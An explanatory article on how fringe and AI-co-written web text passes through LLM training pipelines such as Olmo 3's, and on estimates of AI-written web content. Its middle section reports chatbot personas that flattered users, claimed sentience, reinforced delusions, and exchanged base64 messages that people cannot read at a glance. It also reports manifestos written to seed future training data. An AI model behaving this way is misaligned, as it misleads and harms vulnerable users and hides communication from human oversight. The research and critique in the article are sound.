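# Fringe and AI-Co-Written Text in Language Model Training Data

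## How web pages become training data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Its developers assemble a very large set of documents, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly adjust the model so that it better predicts each next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word). Most of those documents come from the open web, which includes encyclopedias and newspapers as well as personal manifestos, home-made theories of physics and ideological tracts. People now write a growing share of these manifestos, theories and tracts with the help of AI. Developers mostly use automatic rules to select which web pages a model learns from.

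In an invented example, a retired harbour pilot posts *The Tidal Charter* on his personal website. *The Tidal Charter* argues, in 9,000 words, that governments should date contracts, debts and elections by the moon. He has coined a dozen words, capitalises his key terms, and ends each chapter with the same refrain. He wrote the first draft himself and then had a chatbot rewrite most of it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what could happen next. It covers a family of language models, also called Olmo 3, that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released together with its training data. The paper describes each step and reports how many documents remained after it.

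### From the crawl to a cleaned pool

The crawl visits web addresses and saves copies of the pages. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken regular snapshots of the web since 2007. By Common Crawl's count, the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. A snapshot covers only part of the web, and many of its pages come from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. According to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), 636 million of that month's 2.29 billion pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *The Tidal Charter* is included if the crawler finds a link to it and the site does not block the crawler.

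Text extraction turns a page's code, with its menus, adverts and cookie notices, into plain text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested how much this step matters while building FineWeb, an open corpus from the company Hugging Face. They trained identical models on two extractions of the same crawl, and the model trained on the cleaner one did clearly better on standard benchmarks. For Olmo 3, extraction from 104 crawl snapshots, spanning mid-2013 to the end of 2024, yielded 252.6 billion documents.

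Filtering then begins with a URL blocklist, which drops pages whose addresses contain words that suggest spam or pornography. Rule-based filters apply simple numerical limits to drop pages that are very short or very long, have too many symbols, or repeat themselves. Length limits alone removed 103.4 billion documents, about 40% of the pool. Language identification estimates how likely a page is to be English, and Ai2 dropped anything below 0.65. The last rules look at individual sentences and discard any page that has fewer than five, or where at least a fifth look suspect, for instance because they contain many capitalised words.

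After these steps, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the original number. None of the rules depends on what a page argues. The pilot's views on lunar politics would not affect whether his page was kept, but his capitals or his refrain could each get it removed. The rules are crude partly because of cost. The whole pass took about 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost roughly $11,300, or one dollar per 22 million documents.

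The share of data a filter removes depends heavily on when it runs. Olmo 3's English filter ran late and removed 2.4% of the pool, presumably because other filters had already removed most non-English pages. *Dolma* (2024) reports that language identification removed 61.69% of the web data in an earlier Ai2 corpus by size, even with a looser threshold of 0.5.

Deduplication keeps one copy of each document that passed the earlier steps. In Olmo 3, it was the second large cut, from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Ai2 first removed exact copies, which made up most of the loss, then near copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer, and finally long repeated passages from the remaining pages. Many of the copies were captures of the same page in different snapshots. If the pilot's site had stayed online for five years, deduplication would probably have reduced several copies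 of his manifesto to one.

Penedo and colleagues, unlike the developers of Olmo 3, remove duplicates within each snapshot separately. They first tried removing duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots together, which cut as much as 90% of the text from the oldest ones. They then trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on a deduplicated version of the text that had been removed. To their surprise, the model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Under their method, a manifesto that stays online can enter the training data once per snapshot, whereas in Olmo 3 it enters once and a later step determines whether it is repeated.

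### From the pool to a trained model

A quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of good text. Ai2 drew its good examples largely from chatbot conversations and AI-written instruction data, along with a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and used ordinary web pages as bad examples. A second classifier assigns each document one of 24 topics. Neither classifier removes anything by itself. Together they sort the pool into 480 bins, with 20 quality bands for each topic. Anyone can download the result as Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, where the names of the web folders include the topic and quality band.

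Mixing sets how often the documents in each bin should appear. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes document selection in general as giving every document a whole number, where zero means removal, one means inclusion, and anything higher means repetition. Raising the share of one kind of document is called upsampling.

Ai2 set the topic shares by training many tiny models on different mixtures and using their results to estimate which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The chosen mixture was weighted heavily towards science and software. Within every topic, Ai2 then discarded the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The sampling rate rises with quality score from zero at the cut-off, so a document just above it has only a small chance of selection.

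A page's topic label therefore affects its chance of entering the training data, and the labels are sometimes wrong. In a test sample, about a third of the documents that the classifier labeled as science, mathematics and technology had a different reference label. An amateur theory of the tides could plausibly get the same label as a textbook and enter the training data with it.

Ettinger and colleagues give these figures for web documents, in billions:

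| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 252.6 |
| URL blocklist | 2.3 | |
| Length limits | 103.4 | |
| Symbol limits | 56.5 | |
| Repetition limits | 32.1 | |
| Boilerplate lines | 7.1 | |
| English filter | 6.2 | |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | 38.7 |
| Exact copies | 25.9 | 12.8 |
| Near copies | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Repeated passages | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Quality cut and mixing | 6.5 | 3.15 |

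The early filters' reported removals add up to about 3 billion more documents than the totals imply, so the removal counts are best treated as approximate. The final mix contained roughly one in eighty of the documents that extraction produced. That ratio overstates how selective the pipeline is, because it counts every repeat capture of a page as a separate document. About a third of the 9.7 billion documents in the cleaned pool went into the final mix.

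Pretraining on the mix produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Olmo 3's mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, three quarters of them from web pages. *The Tidal Charter*, at about 12,000 tokens, would make up two billionths of that mix. The model processed 8,192 tokens at a time, so the text would have to be split.

Midtraining trains the base model further on a much smaller body of selected text, 100 billion tokens in this case. The result is still a base model, but with particular skills strengthened. Common Crawl pages from the higher-scoring part of the pool supplied 22.5% of the tokens, a smaller share than ordinary web pages had in the earlier training. Well over half of the mix was synthetic, mostly text that language models had written or rewritten to teach mathematics, coding and question answering. A short stage of training on long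 documents followed.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The main Olmo 3 models learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and last by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the same broad order, with generic text first and specific datasets afterwards, as typical of large language models. Because developers pick or generate the later material for a purpose, a stray manifesto is most likely to enter through the pretraining data.

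### Fringe, idiosyncratic and AI-co-written text

The pilot's page belongs to three categories at once. They are worth keeping apart, because a filter that catches one may miss another.

Fringe text is self-published writing that promotes views far from those of established institutions, whether or not those views are true. Idiosyncratic text is writing that is unusual in vocabulary, form or argument, whatever its views. AI-co-written text is text that a language model has drafted or substantially rewritten at a person's prompting. A sober, well-edited essay that calls for abolishing money, written without AI, is fringe but neither idiosyncratic nor AI-co-written. A beekeeper's diary that gives orthodox advice about bees in invented spelling is idiosyncratic but not fringe. A conventional page of boiler tips that a chatbot drafted for a plumber is AI-co-written but neither fringe nor idiosyncratic.

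One category can also mask another. The chatbot that rewrote *The Tidal Charter* may have removed some of the capitals and invented words but kept the programme. The page would then be just as fringe but less idiosyncratic, so a rule about capital letters would no longer catch it.

### Why most of the evidence comes from open pipelines

The counts above exist because some developers publish their training data. Ai2 did so again on 30 November 2026, when its *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models along with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). Such releases let researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning*, from August 2026, describes a case where dialogue-rich writing about people and their interactions had an outsized influence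 on social reasoning.

Leading companies disclose far less. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation choices as trade secrets, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawls. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque areas. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

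California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the practices and reasoning behind the datasets stay hidden. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that California's statute also does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The pilot could learn from a summary that a company used web crawls from certain years, but not whether those crawls included his page.

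Judging how closely open pipelines resemble closed ones is therefore partly guesswork. There is some reason to expect them to be similar, because open developers borrow from one another and from what companies have published. FineWeb took its quality and repetition rules, including the thresholds, from MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model, and Ai2's filters closely follow those of DCLM, another open corpus. But Gopher is an old model, and companies may now filter differently. Ai2 spent a few thousandths of a cent per thousand pages on screening, while a company with a large budget could have a capable language model read the pages. Findings from open corpora are probably a better guide to the kinds of mistakes filters make than to the exact share of manifestos in a commercial model's training data.

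The number of pages like *The Tidal Charter* that enter the training data depends on how many people publish and how the filters score them. The filters may also remove other kinds of writing. *Dolma* calls the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological", and a rule that penalises unusual prose may remove writing in a dialect as easily as fringe writing. How the included pages affect a model is a separate question, because a single manifesto is a tiny fraction of the corpus but thousands of them may share the same ideas and phrases. Researchers have measured several of these steps separately, but no known study follows AI-assisted manifestos from publication to a model's behaviour. Any account of the whole process therefore has to combine findings from different corpora and models.

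## Who writes fringe texts with AI, and why

Two groups of people who publish fringe texts with AI have drawn attention since early 2025. Some post manifestos on behalf of a chatbot character they believe has become conscious. Others write theories of physics, mathematics or the mind with a chatbot's help, and often send them to preprint servers, public archives for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. People who write ordinary political tracts with AI, like the harbour pilot, have received much less study.

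Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a long post from September 2025 on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest account of the manifestos.

### Lopez's account of spiral personas

Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were producing in the conversations that the press had linked to psychosis. She searched Reddit and a few other websites by hand, without AI help, and estimates that she went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts. Most did not involve psychosis, but they had a recurring chatbot character in common. It speaks of spirals, recursion and its own awakening, and Lopez named it the spiral persona.

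Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and then a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. She describes the typical case month by month, but warns that the timing varies a good deal and that she chose the order partly to suit the narrative.

In April, Reddit users, some with long-dormant accounts, took a new interest in AI and later reported having "awakened" a chatbot. Some had started from a prompt they found online, but Lopez thinks that GPT-4o, and almost no other model, also produced the "awakened" character without one.

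By May the user is posting on forums about AI sentience, typically with a short introduction followed by a long chatbot-written manifesto about the persona's existence. The user posts less about older interests and now signs comments jointly with the persona. Users call the human and persona a "dyad".

The projects begin in June. Users circulate "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users also keep "spores", stored descriptions of one particular persona, which let them restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Most spores are for private use. Other users write tracts on AI rights, which fairly consistently demand things such as memory, continuity and the right to refuse. Lopez has the most sympathy for these. The manifestos proper are long treatises on spirals, enlightenment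 and consciousness, which she distinguishes from anything the human already wanted to write. The people who share them tend to be modest and often note that they know little about the subject.

By July some users had stopped writing the posts themselves, or even signing them. They posted more often and in more places, moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts, and the users set up their own forums. There they pasted chatbot replies back and forth so that two chatbots were in effect conversing, sometimes in strings of emoji or in base64, a standard encoding that people cannot read at a glance. The activity cooled in August. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August and brought it back a few days later after a campaign by users, many of whom had grieved for it as they would for a friend.

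According to Lopez, an explicit purpose of many of the manifestos is to place "Spiralism", her name for their quasi-religious ideas, in the training data of the next generation of models, though she doesn't give a figure for how many. She also decoded some of the base64 conversations, and her follow-up article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), reproduces a publicity plan from one of them that called for three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on the blogging site Medium. The plan was meant to recruit people, but anyone who followed it would also publish about 30 texts a week.

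### What one observer's search can establish

Lopez's account is good evidence that the pattern exists and that many people who had apparently never met produced very similar texts. It is of little use for estimating how common the pattern is, because she searched for examples of it and had no count of ChatGPT users, or even of Reddit users, to compare them with. Her material also excludes anyone who had the same conversations but posted nothing.

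The same gap weakens her account of who these people are. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. To know that, she would have to compare these users with others who talked to the same model and had no such experience. Forum posts are also an unreliable record of anyone's health. Her remark that the users ranged from grandmothers to teenagers and from homeless people to successful developers is easier to accept because it needs no comparison group.

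In her CivAI article of March 2026, she reports that projects appeared in about 30% of cases, so the June stage seems to describe a minority, although the original post had called projects "a very consistent development". She also reports that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting spiral material since August 2025. She credits the retirement of GPT-4o, but the model was back within days, and people often drop interests anyway. Without a dropout rate for comparable accounts, it is hard to tell how much the retirement contributed.

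Lopez also uses timing to explain how the rise began. OpenAI changed ChatGPT on 27 March, gave it memory of past chats on 10 April, and in late April released a version that became notorious for sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with and flattered the user. The rise began before the last two changes, so Lopez favours the March update as the cause. The timing does make the late-April version an unlikely trigger, but it does not show that the March update was the cause, because users reported their awakenings some time afterwards and credit the memory feature with contributing. Commenters under the post also pointed to similar themes in the output of much older models. Lopez replied that the life cycle she describes, in which users adopt a persona and then publish for it, was new.

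*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some support from private conversations, which do not depend on what anyone chose to post. It examines the chat logs of people who had been through such episodes. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient and discussed awakening, consciousness or related themes with it at least four times. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. These participants are not a random sample either, but the overlap suggests that Lopez's themes do not result only from how she searched.

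### What spreads, and why people spread it

Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the underlying model as what it runs on. She calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks this behaviour most likely emerged without any human or machine intending it.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas keeps the comparison with parasites but argues that the parasite is not the persona but a meme, a pattern of information that gets copied and can live in both people and models. Douglas treats the model and the person under a persona's influence as hosts, and the persona as closer to a symptom. A persona's apparent good nature therefore doesn't show whether the pattern behind it is harmful, because a sincerely friendly character may help a harmful pattern spread.

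Douglas then applies a rule from biology, that a parasite which needs its host active for a long time benefits from doing little damage, while one that can survive outside the host can do more. A persona in a long private relationship should therefore be fairly mild, and one that drives its user to post all over Reddit should be more harmful. The extreme case is a persona that spreads through training data, since its user only has to upload the manifesto once. Douglas adds that if developers train on the text that today's personas leave behind, the personas are copied by default, without anyone intending it.

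Douglas predicts that distinct strains suited to different routes will exist by late 2026, and if the phenomenon still looked uniform then, that would count against the argument. Lopez's follow-up in March 2026 still described one set of themes and much the same projects, but it came early and drew on accounts she was already tracking. Douglas also concedes that these patterns remix far more freely than genes do, which would blur the differences between any strains.

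A more basic difficulty is that similar texts need not be copies. One commenter under Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while passing on almost no information, because the potential was already there. Lopez's own evidence tends to support this. Some users were upset to find insights they had thought were private in other people's posts, and she reports that GPT-4o will produce the themes with little prompting and no seed. Gizmodo's *The cult of the chatbot is rising* suggests that chatbots are probably repeating cult-like language from their training data. If the model supplies most of the content, a thousand spiral manifestos are more like a thousand pieces by one author than one idea passed along by a thousand people. The number of such texts would then depend heavily on which model people use.

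The blogger nostalgebraist objected that both versions leave out people's reasons for posting. Someone who believes that a chatbot is a sentient being in trouble has an obvious reason to post its appeals. That may be misguided altruism, but a parasite's host does not usually help it voluntarily. nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that notes how its hosts put up large buildings and read aloud in them, but never mentions what Christians believe. A theory of memes also cannot predict which text will spread unless it explains why people choose to spread it.

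Lopez replied that consent does not settle the matter, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. She also thought that chatbots had given many users an inflated sense of importance. Another commenter answered that users often already had this feeling and the chatbot strengthened it.

It seems nostalgebraist is right about the missing piece. Every participant in the chat logs believed the chatbot was sentient, and that belief explains much of the posting without any need for parasites. This explanation is compatible with Douglas's view, though, because persuading people is one way a meme gets copied. The belief also affects their motive for publishing. Most people who publish want readers, but someone who thinks a companion disappears whenever a chat ends may care more that the text survives somewhere, possibly in a training corpus.

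### Home-made theories

A commenter on Lopez's post described an episode that lasted from April to late June 2025. It involved a persona of the kind she describes, but it produced a series of blog posts about a theory of physics that the commenter now calls basically impossible. Evidently, the same conversations can produce both the manifestos and the home-made theories.

Those conversations often begin with ordinary uses. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) opens with Allan Brooks, who had been asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300 in which long exchanges left people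 highly confident of outlandish beliefs.

*Sycophantic Chatbots* also offers a reason why careful people are not immune. It simulates conversations between a chatbot that tends to agree and a user who draws the right inference from each piece of evidence. Even this ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief, because the chatbot's messages are skewed towards what the user already thinks. The simulation covers only belief, so it doesn't show how many such people go on to publish.

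Unorthodox theories had an outlet long before chatbots. The preprint server viXra takes its name from arXiv, the main server for physics and mathematics, spelt backwards. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes viXra as a repository for alternative views, usually those of qualified scientists who can write in the standard style. The paper also reports that searches for a term such as "gravitational wave" returned many viXra papers that were about something else. A filter that sorts pages by vocabulary could easily misclassify such papers in the same way.

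In March 2025 a sister site, ai.vixra.org, opened for AI-assisted papers. A nearly identical server, rxiVerse, followed in July, charging $19 per article. *preprint servers of AI generated papers* lists these and several similar ventures, and describes the gatekeeping at ai.vixra.org as minimal.

The best counts come from arXiv, which is far stricter. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, much as they always had, so the first three years of ChatGPT had no visible effect on their number. This trend changed between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that can work through long tasks on their own.

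Mathematics changed most. Excluding papers also listed under computer science, submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. Contaldi attributes about two thirds of the growth to an increase in the number of authors, most of whom submitted one or two papers each. The number of authors with more than five papers in the month also rose, from 3 to 53. There was no similar shift towards single authors in experimental particle physics, where large teams report measurements.

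Contaldi's data cannot show which papers involved AI, how good they are, or whether their authors hold academic posts, so the figures are not a count of fringe theories. Contaldi's explanation is that the tools can now carry a research problem to completion, in which case many of the extra papers may be sound. The figures do show how much less work a paper now takes. Contaldi had an AI agent retrieve the data, run the analysis and write the first draft in under four hours, instead of an estimated working week or more.

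Polished writing is also no longer much of a guide to substance. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that AI use had reversed the old link between complex writing and good papers. They also estimated that scientists who draft with AI post between 24% and 89% more preprints. Critics dispute that estimate. Contaldi explains that Kusumegi and colleagues date a scientist's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looks AI-written, which is more likely to appear in a month when the scientist posts many preprints anyway.

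Servers have responded with new rules:

| Server | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2025 | Requires peer review first for review and position papers in computer science |
| SocArXiv (social science) | November 2025 | Pauses most papers on AI topics for about three months |
| SocArXiv | March 2026 | Allows AI copy-editing, refuses AI text used word for word |
| engrXiv (engineering) | After SocArXiv's policy | Holds papers with warning signs, such as untestable claims, for longer checks |
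| arXiv | Reported July 2026 | Threatens a year's suspension for unchecked AI output |
| arXiv | October 2026 | Allows two new submissions per person per month |

404 Media reported that the 2025 rule was more a stricter enforcement of an old policy than a new one. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the suspension requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist. engrXiv adapted its *AI policy* from SocArXiv's.

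These rules probably move more text to other servers than they prevent. By 23 October 2026 arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, against 27,692 in the whole of October 2025, so the monthly limit had little early effect. SocArXiv's director, Cohen (2026), writes that many independent researchers want to meet scholarly standards and need guidance, but is also happy to see some work go to servers that accept AI-written papers. A theory that one server refuses can be online elsewhere the same day, and a crawler will treat both sites the same unless one is on a blocklist.

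### How much of the text is the person's own

Texts described as "written with AI" differ greatly in what the AI contributed. The harbour pilot who wrote *The Tidal Charter* held his views about the moon before he used a chatbot, and the chatbot only rewrote his draft. A model trained on the text would be learning from one man's opinions in a chatbot's prose.

Views formed in conversation with a chatbot are harder to attribute to anyone. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who felt that long chatbot use had detached them from shared reality. Someone in that position may write every word of a theory that was shaped largely by months of a chatbot agreeing with them. A detector that looks for AI phrasing would miss that influence.

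In the July posts that Lopez describes, the chatbot wrote almost everything and the user only copied and pasted. A corpus that included these posts would gain very little human opinion and a lot of text with the same themes and vocabulary under many different names. The posts could matter more than the number of authors suggests, because the repetition would look like agreement among those authors. Deduplication would not help much, because each post is newly written.

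An author can move from one of these situations to another within weeks, as Lopez's users did between April and July, and the finished page often doesn't show the change. SocArXiv's *AI policy* bases its rules on how people used the tool, not on where their ideas came from. It allows copy-editing but prohibits whole paragraphs of AI text, presenting a chatbot as a co-author, and interviewing one as if it were human. These rules would exclude nearly everything a dyad signs, but web crawls don't screen pages for how AI was used.

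### Which of these texts a crawler can reach

Ordinary crawlers can reach personal websites, most blogs and public pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site where Lopez found plans for a successor to present-day civilisation. Developers also collect GitHub repositories separately as programming data, so a manifesto stored beside code could enter a corpus that way. Anyone can read the papers on preprint servers, but these are usually PDFs, which need a different extraction step from web pages. Discord, where some dyads set up communities, keeps its conversations behind a login, so a normal crawl misses them.

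Reddit matters most, because Lopez found most of her material there. In 2024 Reddit moved to block crawlers that had no agreement with it and licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. Common Crawl respects such blocks, so open corpora built from it probably contain few of the spiral posts of 2025. A company with a licence could have nearly all the posts that moderators didn't remove. Anyone can still collect copies on personal sites and articles that quote the posts at length.

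Olmo 3's web snapshots end in December 2024, a few months before the rise that Lopez describes. Its pipeline is the best-documented open one, but researchers cannot use it to study how filters treat spiral manifestos. That would require an open corpus built from crawls of 2025 or later.

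## How much of the web is written with AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote or edited about 24% of the longer pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. Other recent estimates range from 10% to 35%. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different pages and adjust differently for the errors of AI-text detectors, which are models that estimate whether AI wrote or edited a text. All the estimates describe the web before developers filter it for training.

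### A sample of five million pages

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. In each snapshot they aimed for 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 most linked-to domains, and picked pages at random within each. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which excluded about two fifths of the pages the crawler had saved. They then weighted the results to represent all such pages in each snapshot.

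Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram, which scored every page, is a free model that the company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which scored only pages containing English, needs no labelled examples. It measures a text's perplexity, or how surprising the text is to one language model, and compares that with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Text that is unusually predictable by this comparison probably came from an AI.

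The researchers could not check the detectors against the true authorship of the five million web pages, which is unknown, so they estimated error rates in other ways. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so they treated nearly every flag in them as a false alarm. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language, apparently often because of a site's template. To measure how much AI text the detectors miss, the researchers ran them on test collections of known origin. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in one large English collection, but only 36% in a collection of other languages.

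A statistical model combined all this into an estimate that 23.6% of web text is written with AI, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These figures imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, just after the last snapshot in Olmo 3's training data. A 2026 snapshot will therefore contain about twice as much AI text as that one.

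The narrow interval makes the level look more certain than it is. The researchers assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Other versions of the model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small pilot, they let the false-alarm rate keep changing, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, because a rise in flags can mean either more AI text or more false alarms. The second detector, Binoculars, does not resolve this uncertainty, since it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The steep rise is well supported, but the estimate of "about a quarter" depends heavily on one detector.

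### Where the share is highest

Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains into tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher when many sites link to a domain, especially sites that are themselves widely linked. The estimated share of AI text was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and rose with each lower tier, to 27.5% in the bottom one. The bottom tier contains nine tenths of all domains and about two fifths of the pages, and includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for almost four fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

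The share written with AI still ranged from 11.1% to 26.7% across tiers after the researchers gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types, so these factors do not explain the gradient. The share also varied by domain type, from about 6% for .edu and .gov pages to 29.5% for .com pages.

The harbour pilot's personal website would almost certainly be in the bottom tier. That tier also includes the sites of businesses such as dog walkers, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants, which have commercial reasons to fill pages cheaply, so the share of its sites that contain AI text, 27.5%, is not necessarily the share for personal sites. Some self-published writing falls in higher tiers, because each page takes the rank of its domain. A manifesto on a large blogging platform counts among the most linked-to pages on the web even if nobody links to it.

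### Why Pew's figure is less than half as large

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, gives a much lower figure. Pew ran Open Pangram, the same detector, on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

Language coverage makes the gap harder to explain. Pew sampled only English pages, and AI text is more common in English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. It is therefore fairer to compare Pew's 10% with the 32.8% figure.

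Page selection accounts for much of that difference. Pew describes no minimum length, so its sample includes login screens, product listings and other pages with little prose. Pew also ran the detector on each page's text without first isolating the main article. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages under similar conditions. Even the lower end of that range is above 10%, although they say the range includes Pew's figure.

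The detector's settings probably explain part of the remaining difference. On pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's set-up flagged about 1%, and the other team's flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. A stricter setting generally raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Pew reported the flagged share without correcting for either kind of error.

Old pages also lower the figure, since a snapshot includes everything still online. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and those pages are probably more likely than the rest to be news and blog posts.

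### Correcting a raw count

A detector's flags include some human pages and leave out some AI pages. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share is then

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

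true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 10% of pages, has a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.45. The true share is 0.09 / 0.44, or about 20%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, about 2,045 would involve AI, and the detector would catch 920 of them. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the 7,955 human pages, for a total of 1,000 flagged pages. The raw count is about half the true one because the missed pages far outnumber the false alarms.

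The estimated true share depends heavily on the error rates. With a sensitivity of 0.72, Pew's 10% implies a true share of about 13%. If specificity is also only 0.955, the true share falls to about 8%, below the raw figure. Pew's 10% could therefore be too low or too high, but it is more likely to be too low because its false-alarm rate is low.

Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested two methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost none of which can have involved a chatbot. Pangram's commercial detector produced no false positives. Before correction with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, the other method put the AI share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest. Correcting the review papers with the error rate for the other papers would have left most of the false positives in place. Anyone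 who applied an error rate measured on ordinary web pages to manifestos would have the same problem.

### New sites and machine-written sites

Two other studies count websites instead of pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English sites as they first appeared in the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph from each through a commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published sites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. This matches Pew's 35% for dated pages, but the match gives only limited support to either figure because both teams used detectors from the same company and the periods differ.

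*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter criterion, counting only sites where AI had generated most of the informative prose. It scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classified the site from the combined scores, since errors on single pages tend to cancel out. On sites of known origin, this method misclassified 0.12% of the human-written sites and about 2% of the AI-generated ones. In Common Crawl, it classified 20.9% of sites from January to July 2026 as mostly AI-generated, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

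That figure is a lower bound, and the true one may be much higher. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with the updated AI builder from Wix, a website company, and their method missed all of them. It also missed all their test sites from several of that year's models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. These misses are the best available explanation for why Binoculars and Open Pangram disagree so often on recent pages. Pangram's commercial detector caught the new Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

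Money seems to be the motive for most machine-dominated sites. About 80% had a clear financial incentive, such as adverts or a service to sell, compared with 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, had published more than 290,000 posts under invented names. Personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-dominated, but some hobby blogs on subjects such as bird care and gemstones were, even though they had no visible way of making money.

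This result fits with the high share of AI text among little-linked sites, because that tier includes so many businesses. It says less about people who write with a chatbot's help. He, Govindan and colleagues deliberately left out sites whose owners write the text and have AI polish it, which is roughly what the pilot did. Whether *The Tidal Charter* adds to a figure for "AI text" depends on the study:

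| Study | What it counts | AI share | Would *The Tidal Charter* count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 24% | Yes, since AI editing qualifies |
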